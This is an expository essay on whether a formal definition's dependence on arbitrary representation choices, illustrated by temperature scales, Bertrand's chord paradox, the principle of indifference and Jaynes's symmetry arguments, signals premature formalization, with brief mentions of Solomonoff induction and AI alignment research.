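# Dependence on Arbitrary Representation Choices as a Sign of Premature Formalization

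## What is representation dependence, and why might it mean a definition came too early?

A formal definition is representation dependent if it gives different results for the same situation under different descriptions. The descriptions may use different vocabularies, measure the same quantity by different parameters, divide up the possibilities differently, or be written in different programming languages. A definition that gives the same result under every description in some stated class is invariant over that class. Arguments about representation dependence have mostly concerned attempts to define probability, evidence and intelligence, including the principle of indifference, an old rule for assigning probabilities in a state of ignorance; the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's confirmation functions, which measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis; Solomonoff induction, a general theory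 of prediction; and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In all four, the results depend on a choice that looks arbitrary. The dispute is over whether this means that the definition came too early, before anyone understood the concept well enough to define it precisely.

### Exact replacements for inexact concepts

Carnap also gave the usual account of what such definitions are for. He described explication, which replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). When the replacement is a logical or mathematical definition, explication is more commonly called formalization. The work begins informally, because one first has to say which uses of the old word to keep. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, gives the example of Alfred Tarski, who set out to define "true" as it occurs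 in "true sentence" but not in "true friend".

Carnap listed four standards for judging the result: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The similarity need not be close. Carnap accepted that biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against everyday usage, because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. By fruitfulness he meant this kind of usefulness, where the new concept appears in laws and connects with theories that already work. Simplicity matters least and mainly breaks ties. All four standards are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, find a standing tension between similarity and fruitfulness, because the new concept can add less the closer it stays to the old one.

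On this view no explicatum is the correct one, and several may coexist for different purposes, which makes it harder to say what a bad one would be. P. F. Strawson complained that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often came from loose wording, so nobody should regret losing it. But Carnap could have granted Strawson's point in cases of premature formalization, where someone fixes a precise definition before understanding the concept well enough. The definition then captures the wrong thing or leaves part of the concept to arbitrary choice, and its exactness makes it easy to overlook how little it has in common with what people wanted defined.

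*What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth), imagines someone in the early twentieth century who wants to measure how much information one variable carries about another, such as a noisy reading about an engine's temperature. In this scenario, Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 when the two variables lie exactly on a straight line. If one variable takes the values 1, 10 and 100 equally often, and the other is its base-10 logarithm, each determines the other completely, yet the squared correlation is only about 0.82. Recording the first variable on a logarithmic scale, as engineers do with sound, raises the figure to 1, although neither variable carries any more information about the other than before. Pearson's coefficient is a good measure of how closely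 two variables follow a straight line, but that depends on the scales used to record them.

### What temperature shows

Temperature was one of Carnap's examples of successful explication. People first had the word "warm", then the comparison "warmer than", and finally a measurement in degrees. Temperature is also the easiest example of representation dependence to understand, and it shows that such dependence does not always matter.

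The ratio of two temperature readings can depend on the scale. If a cellar is at 10 degrees Celsius and a room is at 20, the ratio of the readings is 2. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68, and the ratio is 1.36, so the Celsius ratio doesn't show that the room is twice as hot. The conversion formula is F = 9/5 × C + 32. The factor 9/5 multiplies both readings, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, but the added 32 does not. The 32 is there because the two scales put their zeros at different temperatures, and neither zero marks an absence of heat.

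A bath at 40 degrees Celsius, or 104 Fahrenheit, gives us a second difference to compare. In Celsius, the step from room to bath is (40 − 20)/(20 − 10) = 2 times the step from cellar to room. In Fahrenheit, it is (104 − 68)/(68 − 50) = 36/18, which is also 2. Subtraction cancels the 32 in the conversion formula, and division cancels the 9/5. So the choice of scale is a harmless convention when comparing differences, but any statement about how many times hotter one thing is than another depends on it.

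The psychologist S. S. Stevens turned this into a general test in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted scales by how one can change their numbers without defeating the scale's purpose. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also allows moving the zero. An ordinal scale records only order, so it allows any change that preserves order. Under Stevens's test, a statistic is appropriate to a scale if it is invariant under the changes the scale allows.

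Some violations reverse a comparison, which is worse than getting a ratio wrong. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. Suppose one box holds two pieces of apatite, each with hardness 5, and another holds talc (1) and topaz (8). The apatite box has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring all the numbers preserves the ranking of the minerals, but the averages become 25 and 32.5, so the other box now has the higher average even though the minerals haven't changed. How far this should restrict working statisticians is still disputed. *Measured Inference* (2025) contrasts "measurement bureaucrats", who follow Stevens, with "statistical libertarians", who hold that the type of scale places almost no limits on the choice of statistical method. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results.

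Physicists eventually made sense of temperature ratios by measuring from absolute zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts there, the room is at 293.15 and the cellar at 283.15, a ratio of about 1.035. The Rankine scale, which counts Fahrenheit-sized degrees from the same zero, gives the same ratio, far from the 2 given by Celsius and the 1.36 given by Fahrenheit. (In 1946 Stevens was still cautious, and wrote only that such ratios were "probably" meaningful on the absolute scale.) This took a discovery about heat, which choosing carefully between Celsius and Fahrenheit could not have replaced. But someone who had defined "twice as hot" by dividing Celsius readings could have found out that the definition was bad long before the discovery, by repeating the division in Fahrenheit. Those who treat representation dependence as a warning sign hope that it can expose bad definitions of harder concepts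 just as early.

### Probability, languages and machines

The harder concepts involve probabilities, which here are numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly one should expect something. A prior is the set of probabilities one starts with before considering any evidence, and updating means revising them when evidence arrives. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a prior of 1/2 for each, and it lands heads. A fair coin would do that half the time and a two-headed coin always, so the probability that the coin is fair becomes (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. The rule for updating is fixed, but it doesn't determine the prior.

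A formal language is an artificial language with an explicit list of symbols and exact rules for combining them. Its predicates are symbols for properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates Carnap's theory with a language that has one predicate, B, and names for four individuals. Each individual either has B or lacks it, so the language can express 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete descriptions of them, and a prior divides a total probability of 1 among these descriptions. Adding a second predicate would increase the number of descriptions to 256.

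A universal machine is an abstract computer that can run any program, given a suitable encoding. For most purposes, one can think of it as a general programming language. There are infinitely many, and a programmer can use any one of them to write an interpreter for any other. Solomonoff induction needs one because it favors hypotheses with short programs, and the length of a program depends on the language. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Wei Dai found it confusing that a theory meant to formalize Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, has a free parameter. He asked whether this means complexity is subjective.

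### The argument for the warning sign

*Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Koller, defines invariance precisely. Let f be a translation from one way of describing the world to another, such as the one that turns "6 feet tall" into "1.83 meters tall". A method of inference is invariant under f if it draws a conclusion from some information exactly when it draws the translated conclusion from the translated information. The numbers 6 and 1.83 differ, but they don't conflict, because each is the translation of the other. Invariance is always relative to a class of translations. Someone might be willing to replace "colorful" with "red or blue or green" but not "red" with "sparrow".

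Their first example shows a conflict that no translation removes. Two people know nothing about an object in a closed box, and both assign equal probability to every combination of properties they can describe. One has only the word "colorful", so she sees two possibilities and gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colorful. The other has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and by "colorful" he means having at least one of these colors. Each color may be present or absent, which makes eight possibilities. Seven of them include at least one color, so he gives a probability of 7/8.

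These two people have the same information about the box and have applied the same rule without error. Their answers, 7/8 and 1/2, are not the same quantity in different units, as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists probability among the absolute scales, which permit no conversion. At most one of the answers is therefore right, but nothing in the ordinary idea of what to expect on no evidence favors either one word or three, so the difference must come from the vocabulary. This means the concept was formalized too soon, in one of two ways. Either it contains something that would have settled the question and whoever wrote the rule missed it, or it has no definite answer in such cases and they insisted on a number anyway.

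The most doubtful premise is that the two people have the same information. Halpern and Koller report a competing intuition, that representation does and should matter, and they take their own results to support the claim that a choice of language carries a great deal of information. Perhaps someone with three color words knows something about how objects vary. But a fourth color word would change his answer to 15/16, and it is hard to see what learning a word could have taught him about the box. This objection seems right for toy vocabularies, but it is much less convincing for a mature science, whose words have survived because they sort things in ways that help prediction.

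If the argument works even roughly, it offers a quick test, which Carnap's standards do not. A concept may take decades to prove fruitful, but anyone can redescribe an example and recompute the verdict in an afternoon. Such a test would be useful to some researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because they want formal definitions of agency, goals or intelligence and cannot wait for decades of use. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* describes a group in the field who think substantive progress is unlikely without first answering questions such as what it means for part of the world to optimize. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that people are good at turning mathematics into engineering but "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math,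 without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, which some sophisticated thinkers had called a perfect theory of induction but which he said falls short for relatively subtle reasons. He thought such mistakes could be fatal once someone builds an AI that improves itself.

### The objection from convention

One objection is that every formalism contains some convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that this is undisputed for measurement, since the choice between meters and inches depends on agreement among people and not on facts about nature. Carnap's standards strengthen the objection, because an exact definition has to belong to some exact language, and somebody has to choose that language. Explication is also supposed to decide cases that the old concept left open, so if doing this were a fault, every explication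 would be faulty. For example, before Tarski it was unclear what to make of the sentence "This sentence is not true"; after an explication like his, it may turn out not to be a well-formed sentence.

A partial answer is that when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, everyone who adopted the new definition reached the same verdict about whales, whereas the two people with the box have adopted the same definition and still disagree. A committee could end their disagreement by publishing an official list of color words, just as it could order the whole world to use Celsius. Everybody would then agree that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10, but that would still be false.

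But the objection does show that a failure of invariance alone is not enough to condemn a definition. Weather forecasters have long used Celsius without harm because they need to know which day is warmer and by how much, but not how many times warmer, which depends on where the scale puts zero. The problem is worse for a theory of evidence when the number it assigns to a hypothesis varies, because that number is what people wanted from the theory. The cases in between are harder. If the dependence has a fixed upper limit, for instance, or fades as evidence accumulates, it is not obvious how heavily it should count against the definition.

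## Why does equal ignorance give several answers in Bertrand's chord problem?

The two people who disagreed about the closed box were both following the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. Jacob Bernoulli formulated it as the principle of insufficient reason, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its current name in 1921.

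With dice and cards, the rule is hard to deny. A die has six faces and only one can land on top, so someone with no reason to favor any face gives each a probability of 1/6. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, calls the rule a necessary truth. He argues that if you have as much reason to expect any card in a shuffled pack as any other, it would make no sense for the king of hearts and the ace of spades to have different probabilities for you.

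The principle also did well outside gambling. Bas van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989) describes a famous 18th-century success. Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines, two needle lengths apart, would land across a line. He treated every position and every angle as equally likely and got 1/π, or about 0.318. Later experiments have agreed very closely with this. Daniel Bernoulli reasoned similarly about the solar system in the 1730s. The six known planets all had orbits within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, although the angle could have been anything up to 90. He put the probability of this happening by chance at (7.5/90)⁶, about 3 in 10 million, and concluded that the planets had a common origin.

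### Three ways to draw a chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand attacked this way of reasoning in his *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). His best-known example concerns chords, the line segments that join two points on a circle. If we draw a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle?

Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle then has length √3 and is 1/2 from the center. Chords farther from the center are shorter, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it is less than 1/2 from the center. We can now apply the principle in three ways.

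Suppose we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, with every point on the circumference equally likely. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The three corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Or we can pick any radius, choose a point on it at random, and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius at that point. The chord is long if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

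We can also choose a chord by its midpoint, since every point inside the circle except the center is the midpoint of exactly one chord. If the midpoint is equally likely to fall in any two regions of equal area, the probability is the fraction of the disc's area that lies within 1/2 of the center. The disc of radius 1/2 has area π/4 and the whole disc has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

The methods also disagree about chords of other lengths. *Intersections of random chords of a circle* gives the probability that a chord in a circle of radius 1 passes within a distance r of the center. This probability is r for a random point on a radius, (2/π) arcsin r for random endpoints, and r² for a random midpoint. About 10% of chords chosen along a radius therefore pass within 0.1 of the center, compared with 6% of those with random endpoints and 1% of those with random midpoints.

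The answers still differ when we choose chords directly instead of picking points and then drawing a chord. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (Churchill and Williams, 2026) starts from finite sets of chords and gives every chord in a set the same probability. With 100 evenly spaced points on the circle, there are 4,950 chords between them, of which 1,650 are long, exactly a third. If we collect the chords whose midpoints are evenly spaced along evenly spaced radii, the proportion approaches 1/2 as the set grows. (The paper's third construction, as printed, spaces circles of midpoints evenly, which would give 1/2 again. Leaving equal areas between the circles gives the intended 1/4.) Both sets look fair, and giving the chords within each set equal probability does not determine which set to use.

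Shackel thinks we can at least discard the midpoint method, because it gives the set of all diameters a probability of zero. The diameters all have the same midpoint, the center, and a single point has no area. But the other methods also give the diameters zero, because there is no chance that a random point on a radius falls exactly at the center, or that a random endpoint falls exactly opposite the other. So this seems a poor reason to single out the midpoint method, and discarding it would still leave two answers, 1/3 and 1/2.

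### The cube factory

The same problem arises without circles. Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) reprints a simpler example of Bertrand's, in Sorin Bangu's translation. A number chosen at random between 0 and 100 seems to have a probability of 1/2 of being greater than 50. But its square lies between 0 and 10,000, and the number is greater than 50 exactly when its square is greater than 2,500, which seems to have a probability of 3/4.

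Van Fraassen turned this into a story about a factory that makes iron cubes. Suppose the sides measure between 0 and 1 centimeter (his go up to 2) and we know nothing else about the factory. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 centimeter? If we spread our expectations evenly over the possible lengths, it is 1/2. But a side of at most 1/2 centimeter means a face area of at most 1/4 and a volume of at most 1/8, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4 and an even spread over volumes gives 1/8.

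An even spread, or uniform density, gives equal probability to intervals of equal length, but squaring turns equal intervals into unequal ones. Side lengths from 0 to 1/2 become areas from 0 to 1/4, while side lengths from 1/2 to 1 become areas from 1/4 to 1, an interval three times as long. If each half of the side lengths has probability 1/2, small areas must have a higher probability density than large ones.

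More generally, let x have a uniform density between 0 and 1, and let y = g(x) for some increasing function g. The density of y at g(x) is 1/g′(x), where g′(x) is the slope of g at x. For areas, g(x) = x² and the slope is 2x, so the density is 1 at an area of 1/4 but only 1/2 at an area of 1. The density stays uniform only if the slope is constant, meaning g(x) = ax + b. Conversions from centimeters to inches and from Celsius to Fahrenheit have this form, so the principle gives the same answers in either unit. Converting length to area is nonlinear, so the answers change.

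The same mathematics applies to the chords. Choosing a point on a radius makes the chord's distance r from the center uniform, and choosing a midpoint makes r² uniform, which is why 1/2 and 1/4 turn up in both problems. With random endpoints, the angle θ between them, measured at the center, is uniform, and r = cos(θ/2) is again a nonlinear function of it. Gyenis and Rédei accordingly interpret the paradox in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* as a proof that "labelling invariance", a version of what we have been calling invariance, fails.

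Daniel Bernoulli had made the same kind of choice without comment when he treated all angles up to 90 degrees as equally likely. If we instead treat all possible directions of an orbit's axis as equally likely, the probability of an angle within 7.5 degrees is about 1/117 rather than 1/12. For six planets, the probability drops from 3 in 10 million to about 4 in 10 trillion. Either number is small enough for Bernoulli's argument, but he had no grounds for the one he gave.

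### Books of unknown color

Bertrand concluded that the chord question was ill-posed because it involves infinitely many cases. He thought that telling someone to choose at random among them was not a sufficient instruction.

But the principle can give worse results than it did for the closed box, which had only finitely many possibilities. If you have not seen a book's cover, the principle gives red a probability of 1/3 when the possibilities are "red", "blue" and "green", but 1/2 when they are "red" and "not red". Applying the two-way division to each color in turn gives each a probability of 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

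With cards, "spade" and "not a spade" should not be treated as equally likely, because three suits are not spades. We can fix this by dividing the possibilities as finely as we can before making them equally likely. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* calls this the "finest partition" escape and uses Keynes's example of book covers to show where it fails. Colors form a continuous spectrum, with wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometers, so they have no finest division. Making equal ranges of wavelength equally likely doesn't help, because a physicist could just as well describe light by its frequency, which is proportional to 1 divided by the wavelength. For light of a single unknown color, a uniform density over wavelengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the wavelength is above 550 nanometers, and a uniform density over frequencies gives 4/11. So refining a finite case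 far enough may lead to the same problem as in the cube factory.

### Marinoff's reply

Shackel points out in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) that Bertrand's verdict could mean either that his question is clear but has no unique answer, or that the question is unclear. For example, the question of which x and y satisfy both x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4 is clear, but infinitely many pairs do, and no rewording can fix that. When a question is unclear, we have to find out what the speaker meant before we can answer. The principle is in trouble if Bertrand's question is clear but has no unique answer, because it was supposed to supply one, but it may be fine if the question is unclear.

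Shackel therefore sees two strategies for defending the principle. The distinction strategy separates Bertrand's question into several clearer ones, each with its own answer. The well-posing strategy tries to show that the question was clear all along and that one of the answers is correct, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did when he argued from symmetry for 1/2. (In a later book with the same title, Shackel (2024) counts four kinds of solution.)

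Louis Marinoff's *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994) is Shackel's main example of the distinction strategy. Marinoff complained that Bertrand never specified a procedure for generating the chord, which could work on the circumference, inside the circle or outside it. He distinguished seven questions and allowed that there might be infinitely many. Each has a single answer, and the answers do not contradict each other because they answer different questions. Henri Poincaré had given much the same explanation decades earlier. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bertrand paradox*, he held that the paradox arises because each solution assumes a uniform distribution for a different pair of parameters and so solves a different problem.

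This is clearly right about physical procedures. Suppose one machine spins a pointer twice to choose a chord's endpoints, and another drops a grain of sand on the disc to choose its midpoint. After a million runs each, about 333,000 of the first machine's chords will be long, compared with about 250,000 of the second's. These results don't conflict, because the machines choose chords in different ways. Marinoff's reply also answers Bertrand's complaint about infinity, since the principle gives consistent results for infinitely many chords once we know what to treat as equally likely.

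### Does Shackel refute it?

Shackel objects that Bertrand was asking about random choice in general. He thinks there is such a thing, so the question makes sense even if we name no procedure. This differs from asking what Fred weighs, where we need to know which Fred because there is no such thing as what Freds in general weigh. Shackel compares Bertrand's question to asking the way to the bank. That question is ambiguous until we know whether the speaker means a riverbank or a financial institution. Once we know it is the riverbank, it is a single question, even if several routes lead there.

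The comparison with routes to a river doesn't seem to help him much, because the routes all end at the river, while the three ways of choosing a chord give three different probabilities. If two people followed good directions to "the bank" and arrived in different places, we would suspect that the word had more than one meaning. It also isn't obvious that random choice exists apart from any procedure or way of measuring the possibilities.

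His stronger point is that not knowing the procedure is only more ignorance, which the principle was supposed to handle. Van Fraassen had already objected that if the problem must specify which parameter is uniform, we no longer need the principle to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem. Marinoff could answer, as Shackel notes, that giving a parameter a uniform distribution is itself an application of the principle, but the difficult part was choosing the parameter.

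The cube factory shows this more clearly than the chords do. It involves one factory, one event and one person who knows nothing about how the factory works, and "a side of at most 1/2" has only one meaning. Asking her whether she meant length, area or volume would be odd, because she wanted to know how strongly to expect a small cube, and a cube that is small by one measure is small by all three. A description of the machinery might well tell her how strongly to expect one, but she would then no longer be reasoning from ignorance.

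Perhaps she could also be indifferent between the procedures, which Shackel calls meta-indifference. If we give each of the three procedures a probability of 1/3, the average of their answers is 13/36, or about 0.361. But two of them use a point inside the circle and one uses points on it. If we divide the probability equally between "inside" and "on", then split the inside share equally between its two procedures, we get 17/48, or about 0.354. This is the problem of "red" and "not red" again, with procedures in place of colors, and adding more of Marinoff's procedures could change the figure further.

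Shackel uses meta-indifference to rule out the distinction strategy. If it gave one consistent answer, Bertrand's question would have been well-posed and would not need dividing. If it gives conflicting answers, the paradox recurs at a higher level. A defender could still say that there is no probability of a long chord in general, so the principle is not at fault for not giving one. Shackel concedes that at this point the matter is "finely balanced", but then argues that meta-indifference always yields some answer, and that different ways of averaging over the possible probability distributions yield different ones.

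Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replies that the averaging is less arbitrary than Shackel claims. In earlier work, he and Diederik Aerts had divided the problem into two steps. The first is to specify what is thrown, such as a stick across the circle, two pebbles onto its circumference or one pebble into the disc. The second is to average over all the ways the throw might be biased. He proves that if the average treats equal-sized parts of the range of possibilities alike, the result is always uniform, so no further principle is needed to choose between ways of averaging. The stick then gives 1/2, the two pebbles 1/3 and the single pebble 1/4.

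But he also proves that we cannot use indifference to determine which parts are of equal size. Suppose an assignment of probabilities to the line from 0 to 2 stayed the same however we rearranged pieces of equal length, and also however we stretched some pieces and squeezed others to fit. Because rearranging equal pieces doesn't change the assignment, it must be uniform, so the piece from 0 to 1 gets 1/2. If we then squeeze that piece into the space from 0 to 1/2 and stretch the rest to fill the gap, the squeezed piece still has a probability of 1/2, but a uniform assignment gives the space from 0 to 1/2 only 1/4. Therefore, no assignment can stay the same under both kinds of change.

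Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that every solution based on indifference has to begin by distinguishing physical setups, and that whether we then call the paradox solved or the question incomplete is largely a matter of taste. But the distinction matters for the principle of indifference. The principle is appealing for dice because we can compare possibilities by counting them, and everyone counts six faces. With lengths, areas and chords, we need another way to tell when two sets of possibilities are equally large. Shackel's careful statement of the principle for such cases takes this measure of size as given, but someone who is merely ignorant doesn't have one unless the description of the problem supplies it.

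So Shackel's claim to have refuted the distinction strategy is too strong. The strategy protects the use of the principle wherever we know enough about the setup to say which possibilities are equally large, but it doesn't protect the general rule for turning ignorance into numbers that Bertrand was attacking.

Some defenders now weaken the principle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats it as a requirement of symmetry, which for the chord means only that rotating the circle must not change the probabilities. Bertrand's three solutions all meet this requirement, but so do other distributions, and together they can give any answer from 0 to 1. Shackel's 2024 book proposes limiting the principle to certain cases, using a more general principle about what one may believe. Both proposals avoid the contradiction, but neither lets the person at the cube factory derive a probability from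 her ignorance alone.

This looks like a case of premature formalization. People moved from equal ignorance to equal probability without saying what makes two ranges of possibilities equal, which they had not needed to do for dice. Rizza's *A Study of Mathematical Determination through Bertrand's Paradox* uses the paradox to illustrate problems that stay hard because the available mathematics has not yet captured some of their intuitive features. On that view, better concepts might still yield an answer. Jaynes thought the missing concept was already implicit in Bertrand's wording, which specifies neither the size nor the position of the circle.

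## Can symmetry pick out the right representation?

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which chords are equally likely. He proposed applying the principle of indifference to whole problems instead of to events. If two problems give us the same information, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Since Bertrand's wording leaves the circle's size and position open, anyone who answers his question for one circle must give the same answer if the circle is larger, a few inches to the left, or rotated. Jaynes argued that this seemingly trivial requirement leaves only one answer, 1/2.

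Mathematicians call a collection of changes a group if we can undo any of them and if making two in a row amounts to making another one in the collection. The rotations of a circle form a group, and Jaynes named his method after such transformation groups. He thought the method also explained why the old principle works for cards. A question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the answer has to be the same for every possible order. That requirement leads to the same calculation as treating all hands as equally likely.

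### Jaynes's derivation

To make the problem concrete, Jaynes imagined tossing long straws at a circle of radius R on the floor. A straw that crosses the circle marks a chord. He described the chord by its midpoint, which lies at distance r from the center in direction θ. He then looked for the density f(r, θ), the probability per unit area that the midpoint falls there.

Two observers who face different ways measure θ from different starting lines, but they have the same problem and must use the same f. This is possible for every pair of observers only if f does not depend on θ, so we can write it as f(r).

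The next step uses the circle's size. Jaynes solved a differential equation here, but there is a shorter route to his result. Let G(s) be the probability that a chord passes within a fraction s of the radius from the center. Now draw a smaller circle around the same center, with radius aR. Of the straws that cross the large circle, a proportion G(a) also cross the small one, and a proportion G(as) pass within a fraction s of the small circle's radius. For someone who sees only the small circle, the probability of passing that close is therefore G(as)/G(a). She has the same problem as someone who sees the large circle, so this must equal G(s), which means G(as) = G(a)G(s). The only functions that satisfy this and rise steadily from 0 to 1 are powers, G(s) = s^q, where q is some positive number. Converting back to probability per unit of area gives

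f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q).

Long chords are those that pass within half a radius of the center, so their probability is (1/2)^q.

This already rules out Bertrand's method of random endpoints, if the chords come from straws. That method makes 1/3 of the chords long, but where the same straws cross a circle half the size, about 48% of the chords are long. The other two methods pass the test. Choosing a random point on a radius corresponds to q = 1, and a random midpoint corresponds to q = 2.

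The circle's position decides between them. A straw can cross two circles of the same size whose centers are a distance b apart. If its chord in the first circle has its midpoint at (r, θ), with θ measured from the line joining the centers, the midpoint of its chord in the second is |r − b cos θ| from the second center. The probability that a midpoint falls in a small range of distances dr and directions dθ is f(r) r dr dθ, which is proportional to r^(q−1) dr dθ. Moving to the second circle shifts all the distances in a given direction by the same amount, so the size of the range, dr dθ, stays the same. These are the same straws, so their probability must also stay the same. We therefore need r^(q−1) = |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for every r and θ, which is true only when the exponent is 0. So q = 1, and the density is

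f(r) = 1/(2πRr).

To find the probability of a long chord, we multiply this by 2πr dr, the area of a thin ring, and add up the rings from the center out to R/2. The r cancels, leaving (1/R) × (R/2) = 1/2.

With q = 2, the density would be 1/(πR²) everywhere in the circle, and the same calculation would give 1/4. But this law could not hold for straws on circles in different places. If 1/4 of the chords were long on one circle, and the same law held on every other circle with that center, then 1/3 of the chords would be long on a circle of equal size centered half a radius away.

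### Throwing straws

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by standing over a 5-inch circle and tossing broom straws at it. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten ranges of length. The counts matched the predicted distribution so well that Jaynes called chi-squared, a measure of the mismatch, "embarrassingly low". The test could easily have contradicted the result, because if the probability of a long chord had been 1/4, we would expect about 32 long chords instead of 64, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

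He attributed the prediction's success to the tosser's lack of skill, since equal ignorance doesn't make events equally frequent. A precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution on a given circle. But the derivation proves that any distribution of chord lengths other than the predicted one would differ from circle to circle, and a person who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to produce those differences consistently. We reason in the same way when we conclude from an excess of certain hands that somebody has not shuffled the cards properly.

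So the experiment shows what happens when unskilled people toss straws, and it would have refuted a prediction of 1/4 for straws. It doesn't show that Bertrand was asking about straws, or what to expect if we don't know how someone chose the chord. Experiments can also confirm predictions for other procedures. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, twirled a pencil inside a circle to pick a point on the circumference, stood a thin stick upright on that point and let it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of the resulting chords were long. That proportion, 0.339, is close to the 1/3 that Drory had derived, also from symmetry.

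### Which symmetries?

Drory argues that rotation, scaling and translation can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers. For 1/4, he imagines throwing darts, each with a straw that can turn freely around it. The thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the dart lands where two circles overlap, they share that midpoint, but the chord through it lies on a different line in each circle. Moving the circle no longer moves the midpoint, so the density at a given spot can't depend on its distance from the center. The density is therefore constant, which means q = 2.

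To get 1/3, someone stands at the center and spins a needle, walks to the circumference in the direction it points, and spins it again to get the direction of the chord. The size and position of the circle don't affect these angles, so scaling and translation place no condition on their distribution. But the problem doesn't say which way the person was facing before either spin, so every pair of directions must have the same density. Jaynes had rejected random endpoints because they give different results on circles of different sizes, but his argument assumed that one straw crosses both circles. In the needle procedure, the person starts again for each circle.

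Drory concludes that we have to choose a procedure before we can say what invariance under translation requires. He still finds the method useful once the procedure is chosen. When we throw straws, we don't choose their midpoints directly, so it is hard to see what the principle of indifference should apply to. We can use the symmetries of the throw to decide.

Shackel had objected to the same step in the derivation in 2007. Nothing in Bertrand's question connects the chords of different circles, even though a straw that marks a chord in one circle also marks one in every other circle it crosses. The question would make just as much sense if there were only one circle. If we keep only the symmetries of that circle, we are left with rotation, which is compatible with any answer.

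Jaynes said that Bertrand originally asked about drawing a straight line at random across a circle, which would make straws a natural model. But in Shackel's translation, we "trace at random a chord in a circle", which doesn't mention a line that continues outside the circle. Jaynes also suggested, partly as a courtesy to whoever poses a problem, that we presume it has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise. Everything the problem leaves unspecified then becomes a condition on the solution. But as Drory reads these conditions, the darts and the needle also meet them, so the presumption doesn't help us choose between their answers and Jaynes's.

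Sassoli de Bianchi, who agrees with him about straws, makes the best recent case for his result. Apart from a constant factor, the measure dr dθ from the derivation is the only measure on sets of straight lines in a plane that stays the same under all rotations and translations. For a pebble that lands inside the circle, the corresponding measure is area. For two pebbles on the circumference, we can rotate each one independently, which makes all pairs of positions equally likely. We can then relabel the chords without changing the probabilities, provided we convert the measure to the new labels.

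This is some progress, because the choice is now between a few kinds of object, each with its own symmetries, rather than among the infinitely many variables that could describe a chord. It still doesn't help someone who is told only that a chord was chosen at random. She now has to choose a transformation group instead of a variable, and she has no better basis for that choice.

Opinion in the past two years has mostly gone against a single answer. Caputo and Buonocore (2025), in *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference*, largely agree with Marinoff and accept all three of Bertrand's solutions. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) treats probability as a property of experiments with definite starting conditions, which Bertrand didn't give, and says it is "now quite widely accepted" that his problem is not well posed. But Caputo and Buonocore also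 cite Wang and Jackson, who think they have proved that 1/2 is the only correct solution, and Chechile, whose solution differs from all three of Bertrand's.

Jaynes himself admitted that he could not solve a problem much like the cube factory. We know that a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If all possible proportions of wine are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If all possible ratios of water to wine are equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because the ratio can be anything from 0 to 1 and must be at most 1/3. Jaynes suspected that such problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution could be invariant under all the changes they allow.

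### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also argued for choosing the probabilities that express the most uncertainty compatible with what we know. Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy. For a finite list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). If we know only that a die has six faces, the entropy is greatest when each face has a probability of 1/6. The rule agrees with the principle of indifference in this case, but it can also use further information, such as the average of many throws.

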